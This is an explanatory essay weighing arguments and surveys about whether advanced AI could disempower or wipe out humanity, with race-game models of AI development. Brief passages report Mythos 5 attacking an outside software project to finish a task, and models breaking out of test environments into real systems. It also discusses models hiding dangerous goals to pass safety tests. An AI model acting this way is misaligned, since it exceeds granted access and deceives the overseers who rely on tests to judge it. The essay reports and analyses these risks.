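People can lose all their influence and still live long lives. Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction", but several more things would have to go wrong first. People would have to lose their property, pensions and public services as well as their wages. Machines or their owners would have to take the land, water and energy that people need to survive, and everyone with any power would have to be unwilling to leave them a share. The shortages would also have to reach people who grow their own food far from any city.

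Keeping people alive might not cost very much. At $1,000 a year each, supporting eight billion people would cost $8 trillion a year, roughly 7 per cent of what the world produces now. If the economy grew tenfold and prices stayed the same, it would cost 0.7 per cent. Prices could rise if data centres and robot factories were bidding for the land and energy people need. Even so, the machines running a rich economy would need only a little concern for people, or one law they couldn't get round, to keep them alive. On the gradual route, extinction is therefore much harder to explain than disempowerment.

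Some people still think it likely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's personal estimate, from 2024, of a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand over control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch expects the causes to be pollution, resource exhaustion, armed conflict or all three, and thinks the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. Machines don't need breathable air or clean water as people do, so pollution could kill even people who lived far away and owned nothing anyone wanted. But the scenario also requires industries that can keep going without people, since otherwise the machines would soon stop too.

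## Why do sceptics think there is no such course?

Most sceptics expect AI to change a great deal, but they don't expect it to lead to extinction or machine rule. Some doubt that anyone knows how to build a superintelligence. Others think that such a machine wouldn't want to rule, or that intelligence alone wouldn't put it in charge. Some critics call the idea untestable, or say that it serves the interests of the companies that promote it.

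### Forecasting a machine that nobody can build yet

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, sees no rational basis for worrying that AI will become smarter than people. She argues in a video clip that forecasts that this will happen by 2030 rely on recursive self-improvement, yet nobody can say what operations a machine would need to perform to build something smarter than us. If people knew, she says, they would have built it already. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" and thinks superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many technical innovations away.

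Olle Häggström, who works at the same institute as Hattiangadi, replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that nothing in her argument is specific to AI, so it would apply to every technology that doesn't exist yet. Economists' growth forecasts would lose their basis too, because they assume new inventions. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford's dismissal was justified, and Szilard and Einstein had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939.

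Häggström is right that not knowing how to build something is a poor reason to ignore it, but it is a better reason to distrust predictions of when it will arrive. Since the 1950s, enthusiasts have promised fusion power within a few decades, although physicists understand fusion far better than anyone understands intelligence. So Hattiangadi's argument still counts against confident forecasts of superintelligence by 2030, and just as much against confidence that it won't arrive.

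Her argument also assumes that people must know the steps before a machine can carry them out. But in modern AI, engineers reward success and leave the training process to find the steps. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that is a standard example of a hard problem in computer science. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had no human input. Nobody knew the algorithm, so nobody could have told the model the steps.

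Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, objects to the concept of superintelligence. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals through people to all-knowing machines. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and he invited Alexander to answer his arguments in writing.

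Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, says he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no reason for that to happen just below human ability. He also cites studies in which animals that are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, as people do. Something similar seems true of AI, since the models that translate best also write better sonnets and make better forecasts, often without special training in either.

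Alexander then turns to Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures like GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. These mistakes are a reason to doubt Pinker's judgement of how far AI would get, but not his point about experiments. However clever a machine is, it can't deduce how a new drug will affect patients without data from human bodies. The need for such data could slow a superintelligence down, but a machine could still be far better than people at using the same data.

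### What the 2026 results show

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reports that horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in a little under two years.

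AI systems have also solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Besides the Navier–Stokes and 3-SAT results, mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, in November 2026. Sceptics who expected language models to stall at school arithmetic were wrong, and anyone who still expects them to plateau just below human ability needs a new argument.

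It is harder to say whether these results will carry over to work that nobody can easily check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks that are easy to check. They asked AI agents to conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so progress on them may be slower rather than blocked. A success rate of one in two is also low for unsupervised work. If failures were independent, a model with that rate would complete ten such tasks in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

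Time horizons don't measure a model's motives or how quickly a hospital or ministry can reorganise. The results of 2026 therefore weaken the sceptical arguments about capability much more than those about motives and institutions.

### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker argues that being clever is different from wanting something. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and points out that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Like Heylighen, he traces people's urge to dominate to natural selection and thinks AI needn't share it. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* recalls Pinker complaining, in another debate, that pessimists project a "will to power" onto software.

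Pessimists agree that intelligence and goals are separate, but they think a machine could seek power without enjoying it, because power is useful for most goals (an idea called instrumental convergence). Sceptics and pessimists disagree about whether engineers will build machines that pursue ambitious goals over long periods, with few limits on how they do it. Companies have a commercial reason to try, since a system that can work alone for a week is worth more than one that needs constant direction. Such a system will also meet more obstacles, including people.

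So far the evidence fits Pinker's view of motives fairly well, since Mythos 5 apparently attacked a stranger's software project only to finish a task. But the episode fits less well with his argument in *Enlightenment Now*, where he ridicules the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to wreak havoc by misunderstanding its instructions. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 attacked even when it could label an attack as out of bounds, so misunderstanding doesn't explain what it did.

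Pinker also distrusts doom forecasts because of their record. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a reply to Alexander, Pinker (2026) makes fun of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped write in 2025. In one of its endings, an AI releases biological weapons and then hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker points out that 2027, its authors' most likely year at publication, is only weeks away. But the AI in that ending doesn't kill everyone until mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 wouldn't refute that part of the story.

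The failure of every past forecast of extinction also means little, because nobody would be around to record a success. Forecasts of intermediate steps are easier to check, and some have failed, such as Good's guess of 1978 for a machine that could design its successor. Pinker also scorns the odds Alexander gives for AI wiping out humanity, which run from one in five to one in three. Robbins (2026), in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes him calling them "moods with decimal points". Robbins also notes how much the two men agree on. Both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and neither wants to ban it.

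### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they don't expect machines to take over. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are still technologies that people use. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

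Sceptics distinguish what a system is capable of from how much power it has. People have had roughly the same brains for tens of thousands of years, and they owe most of their present power to tools. Similarly, a brilliant AI system can do little if it has no access to bank accounts, factories or weapons. People can also limit a system's power without solving alignment. *AI as Normal Technology* lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access that its job requires.

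Power would also come slowly, because people have to turn an invention into useful products and then persuade others to adopt them. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and the law firms that have to adopt the tool. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories around the motors. AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years, and Kapoor and colleagues think people should work on making the trials faster instead of assuming that superintelligence will remove the delay.

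Narayanan reads the events of 2026 in the same way. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Narayanan responded that this doesn't imply an intelligence explosion is close. A year earlier, people had expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would explode and programmers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point. They release software moderately faster but still need engineers, and it isn't clear that their users are much better off. Narayanan expects AI to take over every task that people can specify, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

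Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He doubts that even this would lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. But he thinks human control could break down in a self-improvement loop with no people in it, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

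That exception matters because it is the case pessimists worry about most. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change, and AI companies adopt AI faster than anyone else. Slow adoption elsewhere would still make it harder for a machine to gain control of an economy, and would give people more time to notice what was happening. But it would give less protection against a machine that could steal access or deceive the people guarding it.

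Slow adoption isn't much of a defence against gradual disempowerment either. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee company heads leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI, and questions whether such a technology could be called normal. If every firm took twenty years to reach that point, people would have time to change their minds, but they could still end up with nothing left to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions adapt, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions would adapt to needing people less.

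### What would prove the pessimists wrong?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that pessimists aren't making a scientific claim. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he asks what hypothesis they want to test and what result would falsify it. He also accuses some of them of warning of catastrophe while building or funding the technology, but such inconsistency would not be evidence about what the machines would do.

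A more serious objection is that the claims are unfalsifiable. If a model misbehaves, pessimists treat that as evidence of bad goals, and if it behaves well, they can say that it is hiding them. The two results can't both make danger more likely, but good behaviour can be only weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that it would pass a safety test 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous, because it would usually hide its goals. Passing the test would lower the chance that it is dangerous only to about 17 per cent, while failing would raise it to 50 per cent. Pessimists who reason this way can be persuaded that a model is safe, but only slowly, by many tests that catch different kinds of deception.

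Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, which is as much a problem for people who are sure it wouldn't as for people who are sure it would. Many of the earlier steps in the argument can be tested, including whether training produces the intended goals and whether AI can improve AI without help. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and their premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that guests who disagreed about extinction differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, not over values or present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

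This also bears on a complaint that Pinker shares with Amodei. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people worried about AI add "one dubious assumption after another" to a chain of abstract reasoning. In Koçak and colleagues' data, optimistic conclusions rested on nearly as many premises as pessimistic ones (an average of 5.47 compared with 5.85), though the count doesn't measure how dubious the premises were.

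### Who gains from talk of extinction?

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He wrote *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Journalists mostly assumed that the people building the technology must know best. Ball argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the supposed danger is part of the myth. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan similarly accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

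In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Turing and Good gave theirs before there was an AI industry, and Ball himself mentions earlier warnings from Bostrom and Stephen Hawking.

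This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger to sell their products. Ball's argument is subtler, because he thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth. Sincere people can still frame a debate to suit themselves, for instance by drawing attention to rogue machines instead of to who owns the machines. That is a reason to ask other questions as well, but it isn't evidence against the claim that machines are on course to replace humanity.

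Opponents of the safety warnings also receive funding. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that the warnings are a paid influence campaign because they want AI to stay unregulated. A large AI company could profit from strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or from no rules at all, so its financial interests are weak evidence about whether the warnings are true.

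## How likely do informed people think it is?

In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave AI a 2 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work. The survey, published as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also questioned members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

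| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get a single number from this table, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. A reader who accepted the medians for 2100, thought the two scenarios equally likely and ignored any scenario in between would get 6 per cent.

The question also covers much more than extinction. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so an AI-designed pandemic could count even if seven billion survived it. A takeover in which nobody died wouldn't count. The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Their median estimate was 62 per cent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 70 per cent for the superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public. Some forecasters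 expected disasters on that scale to lead to rules that would prevent a larger one.

### Surveys about extinction

Older surveys asked more directly about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The researchers had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of researchers gave it at least 10 per cent. Although 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave the worst outcome at least 5 per cent.

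Each researcher also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Of those asked about AI advances in general, 47 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance. That fell to 41 per cent when the question set a limit of 100 years, and rose to 51 per cent when it specified that people would be unable to control the AI. The last result is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Since different people answered each version, a gap this small could be random, but a more specific story may also have made the outcome easier to imagine. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cited against Ball, over half the researchers gave at least 10 per cent.

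Superforecasters have given much lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

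Few researchers bring up extinction unless someone asks about it. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. Karanam considers this a corrective to the headlines about extinction. But it doesn't contradict the other surveys, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem.

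### Personal estimates

The figures that people quote most often come from individuals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives one from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. Two more date from autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one in September, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave the other in November, in a post quoted in Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

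| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord (2020) | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | AI wipes out humanity | No limit |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2023) | 10–20% | AI-driven catastrophe | No limit |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | No limit |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | No limit |
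| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Buck Shlegeris (November 2026) | Maybe 20% | Misaligned AI makes normal life impossible | 1 year |

Ord and Hubinger both gave figures of around 10 per cent, but Hubinger is far more pessimistic. Ord allowed a whole century and included catastrophes that people survive, whereas Hubinger meant everyone dying within ten years. Shlegeris's figure covers only one year, but it includes death, enslavement and "collateral damage" such as a major war, so most people could survive some of the outcomes it covers. Amodei's range could also include disasters well short of extinction. Carlsmith's 5 per cent was for permanent disempowerment by 2070.

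Averaging these numbers would not be meaningful, because they cover different events and time periods. Averages of forecasts are often more accurate than individual forecasts, but only if everyone answers the same question and their mistakes tend to cancel out. Even then, the result can depend on the kind of average. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration gave estimates of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. The ordinary average of these is about 10 per cent, and the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1.5 per cent, but neither is close to what either group believed.

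### Coxon's resignation

Hubinger gave his estimate in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his charge that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

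Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people play this down in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave his own figure. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

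Critics suspected that the warnings were hype to raise the companies' valuations. Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain, because he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His leaving then is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence about the colleagues who stayed. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found those colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. Wennerberg accepts that such researchers are sincere but thinks their calm makes them hard to believe, since most people who expected a serious chance of extinction soon would be frantic.

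Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more ready to listen because most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in the year. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike or Sharma. Hubinger's statement is better evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe, but he gave no argument for the number with it.

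### What the public expects

In October 2025, before Coxon resigned, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that it would become too advanced for people to control. But Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61 per cent of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. So at least 24 per cent must have expected AI to become too advanced to control without ever surpassing human intelligence. This suggests that many people hadn't thought much about their answers, though the two views don't strictly contradict each other.

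A later poll produced a much lower figure. In May and June 2026, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6 per cent counted AI among their top two political issues. The two polls' samples differed, and some people may think a disaster could "destroy humanity" and still leave survivors.

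After the resignation, about two-thirds of respondents in one poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so these results don't show that Coxon changed many minds. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows change over time better because it compares the same concern in 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals who were worried rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share among conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44.

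### How much are the numbers worth?

Nobody can check a probability of human extinction the way they can check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, we can count whether it rained on about thirty of them, but humanity has never gone extinct and could do so only once. The estimates summarise what people believe after weighing the arguments, and they can't be more reliable than those arguments.

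Self-selection could also distort surveys if worried people are keener to answer. In 2023 only about 15 per cent of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part in Grace and colleagues' survey did so. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends its method in its *FAQ*, noting that the invitation didn't mention risk and that most participants were paid. Researchers who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the overall median probably isn't due to people with a special interest in the danger. AI Impacts concedes that the answers don't show how much of the risk is literal extinction and how much is disempowerment.

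Wording may matter even more. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which one group's estimates of the chance of extinction fell nearly a million-fold when the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts replies that this happened in only one study and that nobody knows which version gets better answers. But Grace and colleagues also found a large effect. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116.

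Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and researchers have revised many of theirs. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates that Grace and colleagues collected moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for the other 11. The date by which machines could do every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Such a large change in so short a time suggests that neither date is reliable, though it doesn't prove that the first was wrong.

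Someone who was wrong about how fast AI will progress could still be right about extinction. The chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity this century is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. A sceptic who put these at 25 per cent and 2 per cent would put the overall risk at 0.5 per cent. If recent progress convinced the sceptic that superintelligence was certain to arrive this century, that figure would rise to 2 per cent. A pessimist who agreed about its arrival but put the second chance at 90 per cent would still think extinction 45 times more likely. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues moved their estimated date for machines that outperform people at every task 13 years earlier, while their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

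The two kinds of error are partly linked, though. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is why the experts in the 2026 survey gave a figure five times higher for the rapid scenario. People who underestimated AI may also tend to expect the world to stay much as it is, which would make extinction seem less likely to them too. Superforecasters have since changed their minds about how fast AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median date for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Their 0.38 per cent estimate for extinction predates that change, so it may now be too low even by their own reasoning.

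Pessimists who correctly predict how fast AI will improve aren't necessarily right about its dangers either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. Their accuracy is a reason to take their next forecasts of test scores seriously, but predicting a test score requires no view about what a superintelligence would want or whether governments could stop it.

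## Can the course be changed?

Any forecast of extinction includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Technological determinists think people can do very little, because physics and economic incentives determine which technologies get built. Good leaned toward this view when he blamed international competition and called people lemmings.

### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a bold case for determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded the company Mechanize to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the stream but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

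Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. If either inventor had given up, the world would have had the telephone anyway. Isolated societies also tend to arrive at the same solutions. The Spanish soldiers who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army, although the two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

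Barnett and colleagues add that attempts to suppress a very useful technology usually fail. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Nuclear power was easier to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute. Barnett and colleagues think AI that replaces workers will have no substitute either, so any country that refuses it will fall far behind. In their view, people can only choose whether to speed up the change or wait for others to make it.

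Barnett and colleagues end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that people who think their cause is inevitable shouldn't need recruits. They can reply that recruits would help bring about full automation sooner, which is what they want. Drago's historical objection is stronger. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport, even though their porters could have pushed handcarts. Drago also calls the determinist position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people rejected must not have been important enough.

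*No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, warns that determinists who dismiss awkward cases like the Aztecs as too remote to matter will end up with a theory that no evidence can contradict. But the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts to worry about, whereas modern states watch their rivals closely.

The record of simultaneous inventions is incomplete because it includes only things that somebody invented. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust", and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most stopped. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which it values at between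 $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

These cases show that people don't always build whatever they can, but many of them lacked the competitive pressure that surrounds AI. Some of the weapons were expensive or duplicated others. A cooler planet would benefit every country, so a country wouldn't fall behind by leaving the work to others. The cases don't refute the narrower claim that nobody can refuse for long a technology that gives its owner a quick and overwhelming advantage.

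Even if that is true, people still have a good deal of choice. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation can delay a technology, and a ten-year delay could decide the outcome if aligning a superintelligence takes ten more years of research. People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Drago's example is renewable energy, which investors and governments supported long before it could compete with coal.

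Believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has suggested he joined the race to superintelligence because it would happen without him. In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun named techno-determinism as one reason AI researchers keep building systems that some of them think could kill everyone. Each researcher may be right that resigning alone would change very little, but if most of them resigned together, the work would slow a great deal, because few people can do it.

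### The race as a game

The narrower claim depends on competition, and a simple game shows how competition could trap people. Two developers each choose whether to be careful or to race. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If both are careful, each wins half the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If only one races, it wins 90 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 12 per cent. If both race, each again wins half the time, but the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent.

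Suppose a catastrophe counts as 0, no worse than losing. When both developers are careful, they avoid catastrophe 95 per cent of the time and each wins half of those cases, so each has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. The table shows the other results, as well as those for a catastrophe that counts as −1,000.

| What the developers do | Catastrophe valued at 0 | Catastrophe valued at −1,000 |
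|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 47.5 each | −2.5 each |
| One races | Racer 79.2, careful developer 8.8 | Racer −40.8, careful developer −111.2 |
| Both race | 40 each | −160 each |

If catastrophe is scored as 0, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing scores 79.2 instead of 47.5 against a careful rival, and 40 instead of 8.8 against a racing one. Both therefore race and get 40, although each would get 47.5 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

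If a catastrophe is valued at −1,000, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the other does. A careful developer loses 2.5 instead of 40.8 against a careful rival, and 111.2 instead of 160 against a racing one. The better choice switches from racing to being careful when a catastrophe is between about 3.9 and 4.5 times as bad as winning is good. Both developers still lose when both are careful, so if walking away counts as 0, they would prefer that nobody built the technology.

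Developers' beliefs matter as much as their values. Another developer might also count catastrophe as −1,000 but think that each developer who races adds only one percentage point to the 5 per cent risk. That developer would expect 24.6 from racing against a careful rival and −2.5 from being careful, and so would race. Two developers who dread extinction equally can therefore behave in opposite ways, and if either one underestimates the risk, both are in danger.

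### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams.

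If no team knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, μ is the highest capability a team could have, and e is the enmity between teams. With μ and e both at 1, two teams have a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five teams have an 80 per cent chance. Halving e lowers these to zero and 60 per cent. Surprisingly, if e stays at 1 and the two teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up.

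Because disaster has a value of 0 in this model, it can never be worse than defeat by a hated rival. The model therefore resembles the version of the game in which racing is advantageous, and is little use for predicting how people would behave if they feared extinction more than defeat.

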